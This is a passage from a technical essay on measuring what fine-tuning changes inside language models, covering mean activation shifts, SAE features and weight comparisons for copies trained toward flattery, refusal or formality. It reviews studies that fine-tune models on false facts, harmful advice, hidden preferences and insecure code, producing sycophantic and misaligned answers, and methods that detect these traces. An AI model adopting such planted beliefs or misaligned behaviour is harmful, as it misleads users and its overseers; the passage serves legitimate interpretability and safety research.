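### The mean shift and the constant part

The fine-tuning shift $\delta_b$ has the opposite limitation, because it averages away $e_b(x)$. Whether that matters depends on how much of the change is the same for every input. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) measured this in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, using 18 language models from seven families, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They trained rank-8 LoRAs on 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks and on nine behaviours.

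Since $e_b(x)$ averages to zero, the squared lengths of the two parts add up:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\lVert h_b(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2=\lVert\delta_b\rVert^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\lVert e_b(x)\rVert^2.$$

Gröger and colleagues call the average squared length the energy of the change, and define the field share as the fraction of it that belongs to the constant part:

$$\text{field share}=\frac{\lVert\delta_b\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\lVert h_b(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2}.$$

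A field share of 100% would mean that fine-tuning moved every input by the same vector. The measurements are from the last token of the prompt, averaged over layers. The field share was 83% on the tasks and 71% on the behaviours. The average cosine between the change on an individual input and the constant part was 0.91 on the tasks and 0.84 on the behaviours. Full fine-tuning on the 17 tasks gave almost the same field share, 81%.

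This looks like a strong discovery about training, but a control experiment weakens it. A LoRA with random weights and no training also moved inputs in much the same direction, with a cosine of 0.84 on the tasks and 0.66 on the behaviours. The reason is the large fixed part of the activations. At any one weight matrix, a LoRA adds

$$\Delta W z(x)=\Delta W\mu+\Delta W\big(z(x)-\mu\big),$$

where $z(x)$ is the vector entering the matrix and $\mu$ is its average over inputs. If $\mu$ is long compared with the variation around it, then nearly any $\Delta W$ will add a mostly constant vector. The trained field shares are close to the squares of the trained cosines (0.91² is 0.83, and 0.84² is 0.71). If the same held for the random LoRA, its field share would be about 71% on the tasks and 44% on the behaviours. So a high field share is not much evidence that training looked for a constant solution.

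The direction of the constant part is more informative. Gröger and colleagues separately trained a "shift adapter", which adds one vector per layer to the residual stream at every token of every input. The LoRA's mean shift had a cosine of 0.64 with the shift adapter's on the tasks and 0.53 on the behaviours, compared with 0.06 and 0.07 for the random LoRA. Two quite different ways of training on the same data thus moved the model in related directions.

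They then intervened on the trained LoRAs in two ways. The first replaced what the LoRA adds at each matrix with its constant part $\Delta W\mu$, at every token. The second subtracted $\Delta W\mu$ and left the rest. The table shows how much of the LoRA's improvement over the starting model remained on new inputs.

| What the LoRA learned | Only the constant part | Constant part removed |
|---|---|---|
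| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Four traits: French, pirate, grumpy critic, bullet points | 88% | 33% |
| Three transformations: copying the input, returning its last word, echoing it under a condition | 92% | 57% |
| Cipher: replacing the first letter by a fixed rule | 84% | 33% |
| Lookup: answering with a word that an arbitrary table assigns to the first letter | 64% | 19% |

The constant part alone kept 86% of the gain over all nine behaviours. Gröger and colleagues scored French and the two personas by overlap with the wording of model answers. This measure is crude, so they also counted the replies that a language identifier labelled as French. By that count, the constant part alone kept 99% of the gain, and the LoRA without it kept 16%.

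The two columns add up to more than 100% in most rows, so the parts are partly redundant. On the tasks, the 61% also depends on how the constant part is removed. Estimating it separately for the earlier prompt tokens and the last token, then removing each estimate where it applies, left 84% of the gain. Removing everything the LoRA adds along the constant direction left 75%. The constant part is therefore sufficient for most of the gain on the tasks, but not strictly necessary. Traits such as writing in French seem to depend on it much more.

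This is the main justification for summarising a fine-tune by its mean shift. A developer who keeps $\delta_b$ and discards the rest is keeping the part that can produce most of the behaviour on its own. (Strictly, the interventions used one constant vector per weight matrix, whereas $\delta_b$ is what those vectors add up to after passing through the layers. The shift adapter closes most of this gap, because it acts on the residual stream directly. On the tasks its average accuracy was 0.746, against 0.745 for the LoRA and 0.620 for the starting model.)

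The experiments also support measuring the activations just before the reply. When Gröger and colleagues estimated the constant part from all prompt tokens instead of the last one, it kept only 55% of the gain on the traits. On six tasks and behaviours that require written answers, a LoRA active only while the model read the prompt kept 83% of its gain, and one active only while it wrote the answer kept 12%.

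### When the mean shift is a poor summary

The lookup table has the lowest figure because its arbitrary pairings of letters and words have to be learned from the training data, and a different word for each letter is hard to store in a vector that is the same for all of them. The starting model can already write French, repeat an input or play a pirate, so training only has to select those behaviours.

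However, a shift adapter trained directly on lookup tables learned around 200 entries before its performance fell. The LoRAs relied less on a constant shift as the tables grew. The constant part of the LoRA kept 76% of the gain with 100 entries and 14% with 500.

A conditional behaviour is a different matter from an arbitrary one. One might expect a constant shift to fail for a copy that flatters only users who state a belief, since the same vector is present whether they do or not. But the later layers can supply the condition. If $G$ stands for the computation above the layer in question and $J_G$ for its matrix of derivatives, adding a small vector $b$ changes the output by approximately

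$$J_G\big(h(x)\big)\,b,$$

which depends on $x$ even though $b$ does not. The constant part worked well on the transformations, one of which was to echo the input only when a condition held. Sycophancy about facts probably resembles this case more than the lookup table, because the model can already recognise a claim and repeat it. The wrong-answer control in the previous section is less safe. If its training replies contain arbitrary falsehoods and training runs long enough to memorise them, part of what it learns will be a lookup table.

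The nine behaviours did not include refusal or sycophancy, so applying these percentages to those two is an extrapolation. The constant part can also be large but contribute little to the behaviour. When Gröger and colleagues trained weight updates without the rank limit, the constant part in SmolLM2 1.7B had 98% of the energy of what the update added, but kept only 2% of the gain on the traits and transformations when used alone. That model was an outlier, and across models the constant part kept an average of 69% of the gain on the traits. The developer should report the field share with each mean shift, but treat neither as a measure of causal importance, which requires the tests described later.

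### Projections on behaviour directions

A mean shift has as many entries as the residual stream, and none of them has a name. Projecting it onto a behaviour direction gives a single interpretable number. Nghiem and colleagues do this at each checkpoint $k$ of training and divide by the length of the starting model's average activation:

$$\frac{(\bar h^{(k)}-\bar h^{(0)})\cdot d}{\lVert\bar h^{(0)}\rVert}.$$

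Dividing makes the numbers comparable between models with long and short activations. A negative number for sycophancy indicates movement towards its opposite. With seven directions, a developer gets seven curves that show when during training the model moved and along which traits.

Seven directions cover very little of a space with about 4,000 dimensions. If a shift has a cosine of 0.3 with the sycophancy direction, that direction accounts for 9% of the shift's squared length, and the other 91% might be formatting, topic or something nobody has named, so it makes sense to report the fraction covered along with the projections. The directions also overlap. If the sycophancy and warmth directions had a cosine of 0.6, a model that moved only along sycophancy would appear to have moved 60% as far along warmth.

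Another difficulty is that the directions come from prompting, and training may produce the same behaviour in a different way. Gröger and colleagues compared LoRAs with prompts containing four worked examples of a behaviour. The constant vectors that the two methods added were almost at right angles at every layer, with median cosines of at most 0.04 on the traits and transformations. The resulting changes in the activations became more similar with depth, and their cosine reached 0.43 on the traits near the top of the model. So a copy may have learned the trait even if its projection is small in an early or middle layer, and the projection could be much larger in a later one.

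### Counting changed features

SAE features promise names without requiring a list of behaviours in advance. The usual procedure is to take an SAE trained on the starting model, keep it fixed, and encode the activations of both models with it. *From Weights to Features* and a study of reinforcement learning define the change in a feature differently, and the difference matters. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the change in feature $f$ is the difference between its average values after and before training:

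$$\Delta_f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\big(z_f^{\text{after}}(x)-z_f^{\text{before}}(x)\big).$$

*From Weights to Features* (2026) instead averages the absolute change, $|z_f^{\text{after}}(x)-z_f^{\text{before}}(x)|$. Suppose fine-tuning raises a feature for doubt by 1 when the user's claim is true and lowers it by 1 when the claim is false. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the signed measure is 0 and the absolute measure is 1. A developer who wants to compare behaviours needs both the signed measure, which shows whether training amplified or suppressed a feature overall, and the absolute measure, which shows whether training affected it at all.

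Nghiem and colleagues compute a third quantity by encoding the average activation with a small SAE of 256 features. Because of the ReLU, a feature that is strongly active on one prompt in ten may be zero when the average of all ten is encoded, and a change in that feature would then not show up.

Feature names can also mislead. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* checks which generated tokens strongly activate each feature, to separate features for content from features for line breaks, section headings and mathematical notation. The same check would help here, because fine-tuning data nearly always differ in layout from the starting model's own replies.

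### Chopra's results and the early-layer claim

Chopra applied Google's Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to all four fine-tunes, at layers 7, 13 and 22. The table gives the values at the end of training for the largest dictionary.

| Training task | Raw cosine, layer 7 / 22 | SAE cosine, layer 7 / 22 | Features listed as changed, layer 7 / 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.960 | 0.874 / 0.557 | 10 / 10 |
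| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.968 | 0.894 / 0.708 | 10 / 20 |
| WildJailbreak (refusal) | 0.998 / 0.980 | 0.898 / 0.707 | 30 / 10 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.976 | 0.949 / 0.873 | 10 / 50 |

The SAE cosines fell much further than the raw ones. For MultiNLI at layer 22, they kept falling throughout training, from 0.740 after 400 examples to 0.557 after 2,000. Chopra concludes that the meaning of the activations changed greatly even though the activations appear stable.

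That may be right, but some of the gap comes from the measures. The encoder subtracts a fixed vector before computing features, which removes much of the common part that keeps raw cosine high. It also sets any feature below a threshold to exactly zero, so a slight movement in the activations can push a feature across the threshold and change the code abruptly, whether or not the movement has any meaning. Adding random vectors of the same length as the real changes to the original activations, and measuring how far the SAE cosine falls, would provide a baseline to settle the matter. Chopra reports no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 0.557 is due to training on MultiNLI in particular.

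Chopra also claims that refusal training, unlike the other three tasks, acts mostly on early layers. The evidence is in the last column of the table, where refusal is the only task with more changed features at layer 7 (30) than at layer 22 (10).

Chopra subtracted the average shift, found the main directions in which the remaining changes varied, and kept as many as were needed to explain 90% of the variation, up to 50. Chopra then added each direction to 500 original activations, with a strength of one standard deviation, and counted how many features switched on or off. Directions counted as outliers if the number of features they flipped was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Chopra selected the outliers or, if there were none, the five directions with the most flips. For each selected direction, Chopra listed the ten features that flipped most often.

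In every row, the feature count is therefore ten times the number of selected directions. Refusal has 30 features at layer 7 because the procedure selected three directions there. It would have listed 30 whether those directions flipped hundreds of features or a handful.

The three directions may not have been outliers. At layer 7, the main direction for refusal explained 89.3% of the variation, so very few others were needed to reach 90%. If there were only three directions, no value could lie more than 1.41 standard deviations above the average, so none would have passed the threshold of 1.5 and the fallback rule would have selected all three. Three real outliers would have required at least ten directions, with the second to ninth together explaining less than 0.71% of the variation, which is possible but unlikely. The number that sets refusal apart therefore probably results from the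 selection rule.

Chopra's own cosines do not support the claim either. Refusal and arithmetic have nearly identical SAE cosines in both layer 7 (0.898 and 0.894) and layer 22 (0.707 and 0.708). By raw cosine, refusal training moved layer 22 about three times as far as layer 7. Chopra also tested each fine-tuned model on inputs from its own task, so harmful requests are compared with arithmetic problems. All the results come from one small model and one seed. Refusal training might still have an early effect, perhaps in the constant shift that Chopra removed, but this experiment doesn't show one.

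Similar caution applies to the finding that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features, because the counts are small. A language model sorted the listed features into seven groups by their descriptions. At layer 22, code was the largest group for both MultiNLI (four of ten features, or 40%) and GSM8K (five of twenty, or 25%), although neither involves programming. For refusal at the same layer, the share of features with no evident connection to the task fell from 40% with the smallest dictionary to 10% with the largest, which suggests that some of the features seemed unrelated because they were too coarse.

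### Old features or new ones?

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their chat versions. SAEs trained on the base model reconstructed both sets of activations about equally well, but individual features fired in systematically different places, which they call feature drift. They argue that fine-tuning recombines concepts the model already has rather than adding new ones. In a case study of refusal, they found that some base-model features came to fire on harmful instructions in the chat model, and interventions on those features confirmed that they mediate refusal.

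This is compatible with Chopra's numbers, because a dictionary can remain adequate even when the features in use change a lot, just as two English texts can use entirely different words. It also agrees with the experiments on the constant part, where a fixed push was enough to bring out abilities the model already had.

But good reconstruction is weak evidence that nothing new appeared. A sideways movement of 20%, the size of Chopra's refusal shift at layer 22, accounts for only about 4% of an activation's squared length. An SAE could miss that movement and still reconstruct the activation nearly as well as before. A stricter test would be to take the difference between the two models' reconstructions and check how much of the actual shift it leaves unexplained. This test is needed because a fixed dictionary contains only old features and will describe any change in terms of them. Marks and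 colleagues raised the same concern about evidence for their account of personas.

For the three copies, SAE features are therefore most useful for generating hypotheses. If the features that rise in the refusing copy also rise in the ordinary control, they probably belong to the common part. If a feature that rises in the refusing copy fires mainly on apologies, the developer has a specific hypothesis to test.

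### Comparing the weights

The developer could skip activations entirely and compare what training did to the weights. Treating each update as one long list of numbers, the cosine between two of them is

$$\cos(\Delta W_b,\Delta W_{b'})=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W_b^{\top}\Delta W_{b'})}{\lVert\Delta W_b\rVert_F\,\lVert\Delta W_{b'}\rVert_F},$$

where the trace in the numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. This requires no prompts, so the choice of prompts cannot bias it. High values are also very unlikely to arise by chance. For two random matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, the cosine is typically around 0.0002.

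Low values are much harder to interpret. For example, two rank-1 LoRAs with $\Delta W_1=ba_1^{\top}$ and $\Delta W_2=ba_2^{\top}$ write the same direction $b$ to the activations but read from different input directions. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are at right angles, the weight cosine is exactly 0. But the constant parts, $(a_1\cdot\mu)\,b$ and $(a_2\cdot\mu)\,b$, lie on the same line, so the activation shifts have a cosine of 1 or −1. This could easily happen in practice, because LoRA training usually starts with random reading directions, which are nearly at right angles for different seeds. To the extent that these directions stay close to where they started, two runs on identical data would have a low weight cosine.

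Gröger and colleagues trained some updates without a rank limit, and the results illustrate how loosely weights and activations are connected. These updates had a median stable rank (a standard measure of effective rank) of 47, compared with at most 8 for the LoRAs, but they improved the behaviours by the same amount. What they added to the activations was, if anything, more constant. The size of an update does not predict its consequences either. According to *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation*, fine-tunes that move the weights a comparable distance can generalise very differently.

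A high weight cosine between two copies means that training changed them in similar ways, but a low one is inconclusive, so the developer still has to look at the activations.

### What narrow training leaves behind

All these measures rely on the measured models resembling the ones people care about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they do. They studied 33 models, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow data. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to play a game of hinting at a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

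Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its starting version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. They computed the mean shift in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. To interpret the shift, they inserted it into a prompt that normally makes a model repeat a token, and recorded which tokens the model predicted. Between 20% and 80% of the top twenty tokens were relevant to the training domain. When they added the shift to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions, the model produced text much like its training data. For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking began to write recipes.

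A language model acting as investigator then tried to work out what each model had been trained for. It identified the general objective in 91% of cases when it had the readings from the shift and could ask the models five questions, but in 39% without the readings, even with fifty questions. For the model with a preference for cats, the shift pointed to cats although the training data contained only numbers, so the trace can reflect more than the vocabulary of the training set.

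Why would a model change its activations on text that has nothing to do with its training? Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by encoding "baking" all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the shift $\bar\delta$ with the starting model's component:

$$\tilde h=P h_0+(I-P)h_b,\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

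This made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the constant vector was harmful there. The result for Gemma on web text was inconclusive because replacing almost any direction in that model disrupted it.

If narrowness causes the trace, broader data should weaken it, and they did. Adding one sample of web text for every ten fine-tuning samples substantially reduced the trace, and at two web samples per fine-tuning sample the steered text was close to baseline in all three models. The cost was that some models learned the false facts less well, particularly Llama 3.2 1B. Training on ordinary, varied chat data left little or no readable trace in the first place. (That does not make the shift from chat training small, only hard to translate into a topic.)

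The trace of a narrow fine-tune can remain readable even when it is mixed with the other changes from post-training. In one test, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned chat models with versions from before any chat training, so the difference also included everything the chat training had changed. The investigator still identified the narrow objective about as well as before.

This limits most of the evidence in this field. Gröger and colleagues also trained narrow LoRAs, with just 80 training instructions for most behaviours, so the large constant parts they found may partly reflect how uniform the data were. In ordinary post-training, a developer teaches many behaviours at once on varied prompts, and no single vector would help on every example. The resulting shift may well be weaker along any one direction and depend more on the input. Galichin and colleagues studied real chat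 models, so their evidence on refusal is more relevant to practice, though less detailed.

The three copies have this problem too. If all their prompts are general-knowledge questions, part of each copy's shift will encode general knowledge. The ordinary control trains on the same prompts, so its shift should also contain that part, and subtracting the control's shift removes most of it.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the target behaviour. For the three copies, web text would be better than ordinary chat, because chat examples with normal replies would teach the model when not to flatter or refuse. The developer should add the same web text in the same proportion to every copy and control, then check that the behaviours still reach the planned level. Training one additional set of models without the web text would show how much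 of each mean shift, and of any resemblance between the shifts, depends on the data being narrow.

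## Comparing the changes across behaviours

The developer now has a mean shift for each of the 36 runs and can compare flattery with refusal and formality by computing the cosine between their shifts. The same three copies can have pairwise cosines of 0.9 or −0.5, depending on what the developer subtracts first.

### What subtraction does to a cosine

Suppose every shift consists of a common part $c$ of length 3 and a specific part $s_b$ of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Flattery and refusal then have nothing in common beyond what any fine-tune would do. The dot product of their shifts is still $\lVert c\rVert^2=9$, because every other product is zero, and each shift has a squared length of $9+1$. So

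$$\cos(\delta_b,\delta_{b'})=\frac{9}{10}=0.9.$$

The cheapest correction is to subtract the average of the behaviours, which removes $c$ without any further training. With $k$ behaviours, it leaves

$$r_b=s_b-\frac{1}{k}\sum_j s_j.$$

Each $s_b$ has a dot product of $1/k$ with the average, and the average has a squared length of $k/k^2=1/k$. Therefore

$$r_b\cdot r_{b'}=0-\frac{2}{k}+\frac{1}{k}=-\frac{1}{k},\qquad \lVert r_b\rVert^2=1-\frac{2}{k}+\frac{1}{k}=1-\frac{1}{k},$$

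and the cosine is

$$\cos(r_b,r_{b'})=-\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

Subtracting the average shift from each behaviour's shift leaves remainders that add up to zero. If the remainders of $k$ behaviours have equal lengths, their pairwise cosines must average $-1/(k-1)$, even when the behaviours have something in common. This average is −0.5 for three behaviours and always −1 for two, whatever the original shifts were. Treating these values as evidence that the behaviours are opposed is a dangerous error because the result is plausible, since people already think of agreeing and refusing as opposites.

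Subtracting control fine-tunes has the opposite effect, as the earlier case of a single control run showed. More generally, suppose the developer trains $m$ controls, and each has its own specific part $g_j$ of length 1, at right angles to everything else. Subtracting their average leaves $s_b-\bar g$, where $\bar g$ has a squared length of $1/m$. Two remainders have a dot product of $1/m$, since both contain $-\bar g$, and each has a squared length of $1+1/m$. The cosine is

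$$\cos(s_b-\bar g,\;s_{b'}-\bar g)=\frac{1/m}{1+1/m}=\frac{1}{m+1}.$$

| What the developer subtracts | Cosine when the behaviours share nothing specific |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| The average of the three behaviours | −0.50 |
| One control | 0.50 |
| The average of three controls | 0.25 |
| The average of nine controls | 0.10 |
| A different control for each behaviour | 0 |

The planned design gives each behaviour its own control runs, which accounts for accidents such as the order of the examples but not for peculiarities in the control data. All twelve ordinary controls are trained on everyday answers, and if one writer produced them all, every control shift will reflect that writer's habits. Subtracting the controls then leaves the same vector in every remainder, however many seeds are used. The developer could instead have three people (or three language models) write everyday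 answers to the same prompts, and give each behaviour a control trained on a different writer's answers. This needs no extra runs.

The copies can also differ in how far they move along $c$. If two copies both move 20% further than the controls, subtracting the control shift leaves $0.2c$ in each, and two unrelated behaviours get a cosine of 0.26. If one moves 20% further and the other 20% less far, the cosine is −0.26. Projecting out the control direction avoids this problem because it removes the whole component along that direction, but that includes any part of the behaviour that lies along it. Projection also barely reduces the bias from the control's own specific part. With a single control, the cosine is 0.47, compared with 0.50 under subtraction.

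Since real shifts won't follow this algebra exactly, the developer also needs a null distribution, the cosines the procedure produces when there is no behaviour to find. One way to get it is to treat two controls as behaviours, subtract the remaining controls as usual, and record the cosine. The two stand-ins should come from different writers. If all the controls had the same data, subtraction would cancel the peculiarities of that data, and the null would look cleaner than the real comparison. Three writers and two sets of prompts allow only six such comparisons, which is enough to expose a gross artefact but too few to support a claim of statistical significance.

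Random vectors are a simpler baseline, but a poor one. The cosine between two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.016 for a residual stream of 4,096 entries. This is because the axes can be rotated so that the first vector lies along the first axis, which makes the cosine equal to the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ entries add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$.

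Real activations do not spread evenly over their dimensions. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th axis, the effective number of dimensions is roughly

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

which equals $d$ only if all the variances are equal. If a single axis holds half the variance, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is at most 4, however wide the stream, and unrelated vectors will often have cosines of 0.3 to 0.5. A cosine of 0.2 between flattery and refusal would be about twelve times the chance level for random vectors and could still mean nothing.

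### Drift along seven traits

None of the studies reported here trains sycophancy, refusal and style under matched conditions, so the evidence has to come from other behaviours. Nghiem and colleagues produced one of the most comparable sets of models by fine-tuning four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters separately on insecure code, compliance with harmful requests, bad medical advice, and harmless school mathematics, with three seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They described each of the 48 final shifts by its projections on seven behaviour directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence.

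Principal component analysis finds the axes along which a set of vectors varies most. Here one axis explained 78.6% of the variance (65.5% in an earlier version of the paper). Along this axis, fine-tuning mainly lowered harmlessness (weight 0.60) and helpfulness (0.52). It raised power-seeking and confidence (about 0.3 each) and sycophancy (about 0.2). Leaving out any one dataset barely changed the axis's direction, with a cosine of at least 0.989 between the original axis and the recomputed one.

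A single axis could be an artefact of overlap between the trait directions. The first four traits have mostly positive cosines with one another and negative ones with the other three. In Gemma, the average cosine is 0.38 within the first group and −0.45 between the groups. A random shift that raised harmlessness would therefore tend to raise honesty and lower power-seeking, so the seven scores would fall along one axis even if training had no preferred direction.

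Nghiem and colleagues ran three checks. First, they whitened the scores by multiplying them by $G^{-1/2}$, where $G$ is the 7-by-7 matrix of dot products between the trait directions. Completely random drift gives scores whose covariance is proportional to $G$. Whitening makes that covariance proportional to the identity, so random drift would no longer favour any axis. Second, they replaced every shift with a random vector of the same length and recomputed the first axis, repeating this 1,000 times. Third, they analysed the full shifts without using the traits. The table gives the share of variance on the first axis.

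| Model | Seven traits | After whitening | Random drift, 95th percentile | Full shifts, no traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84.6% | 67.2% | 68.1% | 50.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.4% | 90.3% | 66.5% | 36.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.9% | 89.0% | 64.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| All four | 78.6% | 56.9% | 54.5% | – |

In every model, the seven-trait figure and the figure for the full shifts both exceed what random drift produces. For the full shifts, the 95th percentile of random drift was between 13% and 24%. Overlap between the traits therefore does not explain the axis.

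But random drift is too easy to beat. It gives all twelve runs of a model independent directions, whereas the real twelve are three seeds on each of four datasets. Seeds may agree closely. In the full fine-tuning runs, shifts from different seeds had cosines of at least 0.97. If so, each model really has four shifts and not twelve. Suppose these four are at right angles to one another, three have length 1 and one has length $L\ge 1$. After subtracting the average, the first axis explains

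$$\frac{3L^2+1}{3L^2+9}$$

of the variance, which is 33% for $L=1$, 62% for $L=2$ and 78% for $L=3$. Four completely unrelated changes of unequal size could therefore produce every figure in the last column. Those figures do not show that different data move a model the same way.

The directions of the individual shifts are better evidence. In Llama and Gemma, every fine-tune that moved the model appreciably, including the one on harmless mathematics, had a cosine of at least 0.90 with the main axis in trait space. In Mistral and Qwen, the harmless datasets produced shifts that were shorter and less closely aligned with the axis. Some of that deviation may be noise, because the same amount of random variation turns a short vector more than a long one. Mathematics was also an imperfect control in Mistral, where nine of the 39 mathematics checkpoints exceeded the 6% rate of misaligned answers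 that Nghiem and colleagues count as dangerous.

The distance a model moved therefore separated harmful from harmless training more consistently than the direction did. But distance along the axis does not determine behaviour. Two Llama runs reached the same point on the axis, at about 0.49 times the length of the starting activation. The run trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, while the run trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2% of the time. The two runs also had different scores on the individual traits.

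These results fit the idea of a generic change, at least in Llama and Gemma, but they are weaker evidence for it than they look. Two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.90 with an axis can have a cosine as low as 0.62 with each other. The seven traits may also cover only a small part of what changed. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Nghiem and colleagues examined a steering direction for emergent misalignment that Soligo and colleagues had found in 2025. Only 0.34% of its squared length lay in the space spanned by the seven traits, essentially no more than for a random direction. If the traits held 5% of the squared length of each of two shifts, and the remaining parts were at right angles to each other, a cosine of 0.98 in trait space would correspond to a cosine of 0.05 overall.

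None of the main runs trains sycophancy or refusal. The closest one trains compliance with harmful requests, which is roughly the opposite of refusal. A test of LoRA rank does include a dataset labelled "sycophancy", but it only compares fine-tunes on the same dataset at different ranks, so it doesn't show whether training on sycophancy changes a model in the same way as training on bad medical advice.

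### Matched harmful and harmless training

Insecure code and school mathematics differ in almost every respect, so it's hard to attribute a difference between their shifts to harm. Nghiem and colleagues therefore built a matched control. For each seed, they took 1,000 prompts about extreme sports, with first-person stories endorsing recklessness as replies. GPT-4o wrote a second reply to each prompt, a safety-conscious sports story. Both fine-tunes for a given seed used the same prompts and differed only in the replies, as in the design for the three copies.

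| Model | Misaligned answers after reckless / safe stories | Length of drift across the seven traits, reckless / safe | Safe drift as a share of reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 22.2% / 0.0% | 0.57 / 0.41 | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% / 0.5% | 0.28 / 0.18 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% / 0.0% | 0.23 / 0.08 | 36% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% / 0.0% | 0.39 / 0.12 | 31% |

The safe stories produced almost no misaligned answers, yet they moved Llama and Qwen about two thirds as far as the reckless stories did, or more. This shift is measured on traits that are supposed to capture alignment, so it is not just a change of topic. Perhaps a first-person sports story is far from how these two models normally talk, and answering in that voice lowers their helpfulness scores.

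How much of the reckless model's drift comes from recklessness cannot be determined from the lengths alone. If the two Llama shifts point the same way, the difference between them has a length of 0.16, and the reckless model has only moved further in the same direction. If they are at right angles, the difference has a length of 0.70, longer than either shift. For the three copies, the developer should first compute the difference vectors, flattery minus control and refusal minus control, and then compare them.

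This experiment also shows why using one control for all behaviours is risky. A developer who had used school mathematics as the control for reckless sports stories would have attributed every effect of training on sports stories to recklessness. The planned design avoids this by using the same prompts throughout, but refusals, flattery and formal prose still belong to different genres. The matched control for a refusal would be a reply of the same length, with the same polite opening, that then answers the question. Such a reply would be unusual but not difficult to write.

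### How similar two runs can be

In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) measured similarity both between behaviours and between reruns of one behaviour, but in weight updates rather than activations. They trained LoRAs to make two Qwen models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, multiply in three ways: column by column, by splitting one factor into parts, or by rounding and then correcting. They trained each LoRA on between 830 and 852 synthetic worked examples.

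The updates for different methods had an average cosine of 0.106 in the smaller model and 0.045 in the larger one. Balter and colleagues describe them as nearly orthogonal and suggest that the methods rely on distinct mechanisms. But when they retrained the same method with a different seed, the cosine was only 0.255 in the smaller model and 0.148 in the larger. By the correction for accidents of training given in the section on comparable runs, the cosines between methods become

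$$\frac{0.106}{0.255}\approx 0.41\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.045}{0.148}\approx 0.30.$$

So the three methods look moderately similar and not nearly unrelated. (The correction assumes that runs for different methods also had different seeds. If they started from the same random matrices, 0.41 and 0.30 are too high.)

Some of this similarity may be unrelated to multiplication. The LoRAs mostly made the models worse. Across 432 comparisons, the smaller model lost the correct answer 113 times and gained it once. An adapter trained only on the layout of the worked solutions, with no particular method, also did far more harm than good, so imitating synthetic reasoning seems to disrupt the model by itself. Balter and colleagues used this adapter to interpret the loss of accuracy but did not compare its update with the other three. Its cosine with them would be informative, because the worked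 example shows why this kind of control is needed.

### Turning one behaviour towards another

Instead of comparing shifts as they are, one can turn one of them and watch when the behaviour disappears. Gröger and colleagues did this with their shift adapters. If $v$ is a trained shift and $\hat w$ is a direction of length one at right angles to it, the turned shift is

$$v(\theta)=\lVert v\rVert\big(\cos\theta\,\hat v+\sin\theta\,\hat w\big),$$

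where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one. The turned shift is as long as the original, so any loss comes from the change of direction.

Over nine behaviours and 18 models, a shift typically kept at least 90% of its effect when turned by up to 34°, and half when turned by up to 50°. For the four traits, which include French and pirate speech, Gröger and colleagues also turned one trait's shift towards another's, and the limits fell to 13° and 26°. The two sets of limits are not quite comparable, because the wider ones come from all nine behaviours and the narrower ones from only the four traits, which may tolerate less turning in any direction.

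The cosine of 0.90 in the worked example corresponds to an angle of 26°. Most people would call this cosine very high, but two shifts with that cosine can differ enough to halve a behaviour.

Turning a shift towards another trait could do more damage than turning it in an unrelated direction for two reasons. The first is that the trait shifts may have a large part in common. In the worked example, turning the flattery shift 26° towards refusal produces the refusal shift itself and removes everything specific to flattery. The same turn in an unrelated direction would leave 90% of the flattery-specific part. The second is interference. Even if the pirate and French shifts had no common part, adding some of the French shift to the pirate shift would affect the later layers, whereas a random vector of the same size might not. If the model then drifted into French, it would do worse on any score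 that counts English pirate words. Raw cosines between the trait shifts would help to decide between these explanations, since the first predicts high cosines and the second doesn't require them.

Gröger and colleagues also compared how a much larger set of behaviours is arranged in different models. They trained one shift adapter for each of 75 behaviours in 14 instruction-tuned models. The behaviours included languages, output formats, personas, emotional tones and registers, so as a set they are closer to the formal copy's behaviour than to flattery or refusal. In representational similarity analysis, one ranks the 2,775 pairs of shifts within each model by angle, then compares the rankings across models, because one cannot take a cosine between shifts from different models.

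Similarity between models from different families averaged 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the names of the behaviours in one model of each pair, and every real pair scored higher than its shuffled version. Agreement rose with the models' capability under this measure (rank correlation 0.68) and under a measure based on nearest neighbours (0.40), but not under a third measure, CKA.

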